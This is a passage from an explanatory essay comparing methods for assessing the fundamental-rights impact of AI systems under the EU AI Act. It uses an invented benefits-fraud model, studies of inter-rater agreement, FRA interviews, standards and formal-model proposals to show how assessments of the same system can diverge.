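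| HUDERIA | Any government or company | Rights, democracy, rule of law | Consultation is optional | Four variables, combined as the user likes | Depends on the user | A mitigation plan, or no use |
| UNESCO | Officials who buy AI | Rights and ethical principles | Officials decide whom to consult | Three ratings, no overall level | Encouraged | Officials decide |
| FRIAct | The bank's staff | Charter rights the team selects | The assessing team | A score out of 100 | An invented example only | Measures from 50, no development as planned from 75 |
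| Civil society guide | The deployer | Charter rights | Affected groups throughout | Severity and likelihood | A summary | The deployer decides |

In most cases, the organisation that wants the system also rates its risks. The planned response to each risk, recorded in the last column, matters as much as the rating. Two teams could agree that a model discriminates badly, but one would have to redesign it while the other could describe a complaints procedure and go ahead.

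### One benefits model under four sets of rules

An invented example shows how far the rules alone can separate the results. A national agency wants a model to choose which benefit applications to investigate, and it knows the following:

- It receives 60,000 applications a year, 3,000 of them from members of an ethnic minority.
- In tests, the model wrongly flagged 30% of the minority and 2% of everyone else. That would be 900 and 1,140 people a year.
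- A flagged applicant waits six weeks and then gets the full amount. Most have extra costs and a lot of stress, but few suffer lasting damage.
- The model finds more irregular claims than random checks do, and applicants can appeal.

Experts who use Mantelero's method have to decide who is at risk of discrimination. If they choose the 3,000 minority applicants, exposure is very high because the same bias affects all of them, and the test results justify a high probability. The matrix combines these into a likelihood of 12, or very high. With high gravity and medium effort, severity is 5, or medium. The overall risk is high, as it was for the talking doll's risk to privacy, so the agency would normally have to change the model or give it up.

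If the experts instead choose all 60,000 applicants as the population, the minority is only 5% of it and exposure is low. The likelihood score drops from 12 to 3 and the overall risk becomes medium, even though the model makes the same mistakes.

Suppose the 65 answers that determine an agency's Canadian score add up to 76 of the 169 risk points, which is 45%, or Level II. The agency would need nine more points to reach Level III. The 20 questions about impact are worth only 52 points together, so a worse answer to the one question that covers equality would probably not be enough. At Level II, the agency needs an expert review and a plain-language notice, and the system may make decisions without human involvement.

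A Dutch team would probably rate the interference red, as the ministry did for its fictitious fraud algorithm. That algorithm failed the assessment because of the stigma, but another team might consider fraud detection important enough to pass the system assessed here.

The Turing Institute's 2021 proposal for HUDERIA sorts harms into bands by the number of people affected. If a model wrongly flags members of a minority group of 3,000 applicants, the harm falls into the lowest band whether it affects 900 of them or all 3,000. A fault that delayed payments to 12,000 other applicants would fall into a higher band, even though it would affect only about a fifth of the applicants outside the minority.

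| Rules | Result | What the agency does | The design choice behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantelero, minority as the population | High risk | Redesigns or abandons the model | Exposure is a share of the group |
| Mantelero, all applicants as the population | Medium risk | May accept the risk | The same share, of a larger group |
| Canada | Level II | Goes ahead with some safeguards | The program adds rights to unrelated subjects |
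| Netherlands | Red | Probably rejects the model | Officials weigh the harm against the purpose |
| HUDERIA, 2021 | Lowest band for people affected | Gives it lower priority than the same harm to 12,000 people | Assessors count heads |

The share of the minority is the better measure for discrimination, but a team that looked only at discrimination would overlook the 1,140 other people who wait six weeks for their money. The team should therefore do a second rating for the right to social assistance, using all applicants as the population.

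Now suppose the agency halves the model's error rate for the majority to 1%. The total number of wrongly flagged people falls by more than a quarter, from 2,040 to 1,470, but a minority applicant is now 30 times as likely as a majority applicant to be wrongly flagged, up from 15 times. The rating for the minority under Mantelero's method stays high. A Dutch team would still start from red, but it would have better evidence that the model is effective and might find it easier to justify.

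### Several assessors with one scale

A shared method would remove these differences only if its users gave the same ratings. Nobody seems to have published a test in which several teams separately assessed the same AI system's effects on rights. Evidence from neighbouring fields is mixed.

*Farsight* (2024), a study of a tool that makes developers more aware of possible harms as they design AI applications, reports the least encouraging figures. Three raters used a four-point scale to show how far they agreed that each of 895 harms was likely and that it was severe. Agreement between raters, measured by kappa, averaged 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The raters were judging very short statements, and Mantelero's descriptions of each level should improve agreement somewhat.

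In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors used a detailed rubric to score 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They chose the same score 60% of the time and were more than one level apart only once. They disagreed mostly when a document described a safeguard but included no evidence they could inspect.

Differences of one level had little effect on that study's results, but they can change the outcome of a rights assessment. If two teams agreed on each of Mantelero's four ratings 60% of the time, and their disagreements were unrelated, they would agree on all four only about 13% of the time. Some of this disagreement would not show in the resulting level of risk, because the matrices often assign the same level to different ratings.

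Assessors may find it easier to agree on which risk is worse than on how bad each one is. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), five people with legal or AI engineering jobs rated the ideas from 15 workshops, and their agreement was strong, with a Kendall's W of 0.71 out of 1. Kendall's W compares only the order in which raters put things, so it would not fall if one person rated everything a level higher than the others did. Agreement on order is enough for deciding what to fix first, but not for applying Mantelero's rule that a high risk is unacceptable, because that rule depends on the level of each risk.

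More expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the same mental health answers from AI systems. Agreement was poor on every factor and worst on the items with the highest stakes. The experts disagreed because they followed different clinical frameworks, not because they were careless, so when one gave a high score, the others tended to give a low one. Rights lawyers might well disagree in the same way about whether a six-week delay is "significant" or "serious". Averaging their ratings would hide the disagreement, so the team should record both positions.

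Some of the vagueness comes from the law. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that different interpretations of probability, severity and their combination can produce different results. They ask, for example, which event the probability refers to. In the invented agency, the model has a 30% chance of wrongly flagging a particular minority applicant, but it is practically certain to wrongly flag some minority applicants every year. A team that wants a low rating will prefer the first figure. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of manipulation "risk hacking" and expect it if providers and deployers can choose how to quantify risk.

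Methods differ even in what they rate. FRA counts any potential interference with a right as a risk, while Mantelero counts only unlawful restrictions. Gasiola and colleagues read the Act to mean that assessors weigh the harm against the system's legitimate purpose before they settle the level of risk. If a city lawfully examines an applicant's bank records, that counts as a risk under FRA's definition but not under Mantelero's. Under Gasiola and colleagues' reading, assessors may rate the risk as low because catching fraud is useful.

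### What the assessors know

Many organisations are not yet arguing about levels. FRA conducted its 38 interviews between summer 2024 and early 2025 in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. It also heard from 18 members of the public in focus groups and interviews. FRA chose the sample for variety, and it is too small to give meaningful percentages. People were also still waiting for guidance on the new law. Even so, the same gap appeared in all five sectors.

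| Sector | One of the systems | What providers and deployers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum | Recognises dialects to check where an applicant comes from | Two providers saw no risk to the right to asylum |
| Education | Assesses young children's reading | Nobody mentioned the right to education |
| Employment | Ranks job applicants | Nobody mentioned the right to work or to choose an occupation |
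| Law enforcement | Estimates whether a report to the police is false | Nobody mentioned the presumption of innocence |
| Public benefits | Classifies health conditions for social insurance | Nobody mentioned the right to social security and assistance |

The maker of a dialect recognition system at first saw no risk to the right to asylum, then said that the system's evidence might influence the decision. An expert said more directly that if the system fails to recognise a dialect, officials will presume that a truthful applicant is lying.

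Some people noticed problems without any formal method. One organisation using the reading test realised that children who spoke another language at home might score too low because they didn't know certain words, so it had the provider adjust the texts. Elsewhere, parents got a letter that called the AI analyses "completely objective". An employer checked its system for gender and age bias, but the results led to no new measures.

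Interviewees also gave odd reasons for thinking a system wasn't high-risk. One said it used no personal data, and another said safeguards had already ruled out every risk. The second interviewee confused the risk before mitigation with the risk after it. If one team rates a system with its safeguards and another rates it without them, their ratings will differ even if they have the same opinion of the system.

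*Self-Service or Not?* (2026) found that practitioners classifying systems under the AI Act needed legal expertise to interpret key terms and struggled to define a system's scope and purpose. In an earlier study that FRA cites, done before the law's wording was final, the organisation appliedAI examined more than 100 business systems and couldn't clearly classify 40% of them.

Privacy staff will probably do many of the assessments, and some are reluctant. In interviews for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), one professional worried that assessing fundamental rights could mean "invading some other team's scope". Two interviewees had already used the Dutch tool. ENNHRI wants the Commission to require assessors to have expertise in fundamental rights or to ask for help. Such a rule would make teams less likely to overlook whole rights, though the mental health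 study suggests that experts would still disagree about how serious the impacts are.

The ten completed assessments in the Dutch review by Blijden and colleagues were also uneven, and only four were of high quality. But each concerned a different algorithm or project, so the review can't show how much the results depended on the team.

Experts also need the right information. Suppose the supplier of the invented agency's model discloses only that it wrongly flags 3.4% of applicants overall. A careful team could rate both probability and exposure as low and arrive at a medium risk of discrimination. A team that knew about the 30% would arrive at a high risk, even though both teams had applied the method correctly.

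Sometimes the deployer can't get the information an assessment requires. One asylum authority in FRA's study used AI to find security-related statements in interviews and passed them to the security services, which never reported back. The authority therefore couldn't tell how often the system had raised a false alarm, and a better assessment form wouldn't have changed that.

A well-supported rating can go out of date. Any rating based on Smart Check's early tests, for example, would have been out of date after the pilot. The two security assessors in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* avoided this problem by scoring fixed versions of the software. A rights team can't keep a benefits office from changing, but it can record the model version and the dates of the test data. Without that record, a reader may mistake a change in the system for a disagreement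 between assessors.

### Standards and registers

People have long complained that impact assessments lack a common approach. In *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments*, Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) started with 181 documents and found 38 actual assessment methods. The methods had converged somewhat but still differed in content, structure and implementation. They proposed a baseline process, but saw the assessments mainly as a way to stimulate reflection and discussion. Different results from two teams hardly matter for that purpose, but they matter a great deal when the result decides whether a system needs a human decision-maker or whether a project may continue.

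Standards bodies have since tried to make the process more uniform. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing the impact of AI systems. Just before it came into use, Ceravolo, Damiani and colleagues argued in *HH4AI* that efforts to comply with the AI Act were inconsistent because there was no universally accepted framework, and they found existing standards too general for the purpose. A standard can make two teams' work easier to compare by getting them to describe the system, the people affected and the evidence in the same order, but the teams must still judge for themselves how serious a six-week delay is.

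Ceravolo and colleagues' method uses a series of gates to select only the most relevant effects for detailed analysis. This saves time, but a wrong answer at an early gate can remove a right from the assessment. Teams should therefore record why they dropped each right, so that someone can check the decision.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the risk management that Article 9 requires of providers. If a provider follows them, its system will be legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. The standards don't cover deployers' assessments under Article 27, but they could help deployers indirectly. If they require providers to test and report errors for different groups, the teams that buy a system would start with the same facts.

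FRA found a general lack of examples and evidence of safeguards that work. A shared register of past assessments could help teams rate impacts. For example, a city that rated the gravity of a six-week delay as low would see that three other cities had rated it as high, and would have to explain the difference. Mantelero wants experts to use court decisions in much the same way.

There is still little material for this. Canada publishes its assessments, but the EU database will contain only summaries, and none from banks. A register could also spread mistakes. If the first bank to publish an assessment assumes that loan officers catch nearly every error, as the LoanLens team did, others may copy its rating and cite it as a precedent. Entries should therefore include what happened after launch, such as complaints and measured error rates.

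People also need to be able to search a register. *Developing an Ontology for AI Act Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (2025) proposes a machine-readable vocabulary with four possible outcomes:

- The risk is unacceptable, so nobody should use the system.
- The residual risk is too high to continue.
- Some risks remain, but they are acceptable.
- The organisation has mitigated all the risks.

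A city could then look up every benefits model that assessors judged to have too high a residual risk of discrimination. Assessors would still have to choose between the second and third outcomes, and most arguments are likely to be about that choice.

### Formal models and software

Some researchers want to make the legal reasoning itself more exact. In *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025) propose settling conflicts between rights in advance, with rules about which right prevails under which conditions. They combine this with defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion stands until a stronger reason defeats it. Assessors would go through scenarios of use, from general to specific, and apply the rules to each.

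In the invented agency, the first rule might let officials delay a payment while they check for fraud. A second rule could override it if the delays fall mainly on one ethnic group. A third might restore the permission if the agency pays an advance. Two teams applying the same rules to the same facts would have to reach the same conclusion, so a critic would know that any disagreement came from the rules or the facts. But somebody has to decide what "mainly" means and whether an advance is enough. Ferrigno and colleagues leave the working model and its algorithms to future research.

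A formal model will also repeat any mistake people make when they enter the law into it. For example, Ferrigno and colleagues describe the duty to assess as including environmental effects and a six-week period for input from equality bodies and others. Both were in the Parliament's version, but neither is in the final Article 27. A program based on that description would consistently apply the wrong test.

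Gatt, Caggiano and colleagues (2024), in *FRIA implementation model according to the AI Act*, present a prototype that automates the assessment of AI for courts, which they hope will make assessments quantifiable and objective. Lawyers choose the rights and quantify the levels of violation, and engineers turn these into software. This would reduce differences between users, but the software would still apply the lawyers' judgements to everyone, including users whose courts work differently.

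A more modest use of software is to do the clerical work. Pandit and Rintamäki (2025), in *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA*, divide the FRIA into five steps and discuss what a program could do in each, including reusing information from the DPIA.

Language models can also draft an entire assessment, suggest rights that the team has overlooked and invent scenarios for it to check, but their drafts may vary. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) reports an experiment on AI-produced information in public services. When the researchers ran an unchanged setup five times, 5.42% of questions got a different label at least once. Across eight setups with nearly the same accuracy, 24.3% of questions got different labels.

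For 191 questions in the same experiment, all eight setups agreed with each other but not with the human coders. This problem is harder to notice than disagreement between setups. If every city used the same model to draft its assessments, the results might look reassuringly consistent because they all contained the same omission. *TESSA* (2026), which tests a chatbot that advises small firms on the AI Act, ran each of 100 scenarios three times to see whether the answers were stable. This test makes sense for assessment software too, but developers should also compare the answers with those of people who know the law and the place where the system will be used.

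### What a team can't copy

Mantelero thinks organisations can standardise the assessment method but not its results. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, he offers his model as a blueprint for laws in other countries but leaves the ratings to experts who know the particular case.

He is right that the same software can deserve different ratings, since one benefits agency might pay an advance to everyone it flags while another might leave families without money for six weeks. This also explains some of the differences between ethics panels in EU research. Applicants should expect such differences, according to the disclaimer to his 2026 note.

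But this argument applies only when the facts differ. If two teams study the same agency, the same version of the model and the same test results, and one finds a medium risk where the other finds a high one, local circumstances can't explain the difference. A supervisor who receives both assessments should ask each team which population it chose, which event it rated and what evidence it used. If the answers are the same, the remaining dispute is probably about how much the harm matters, and the teams should say so instead of settling on the lower rating.
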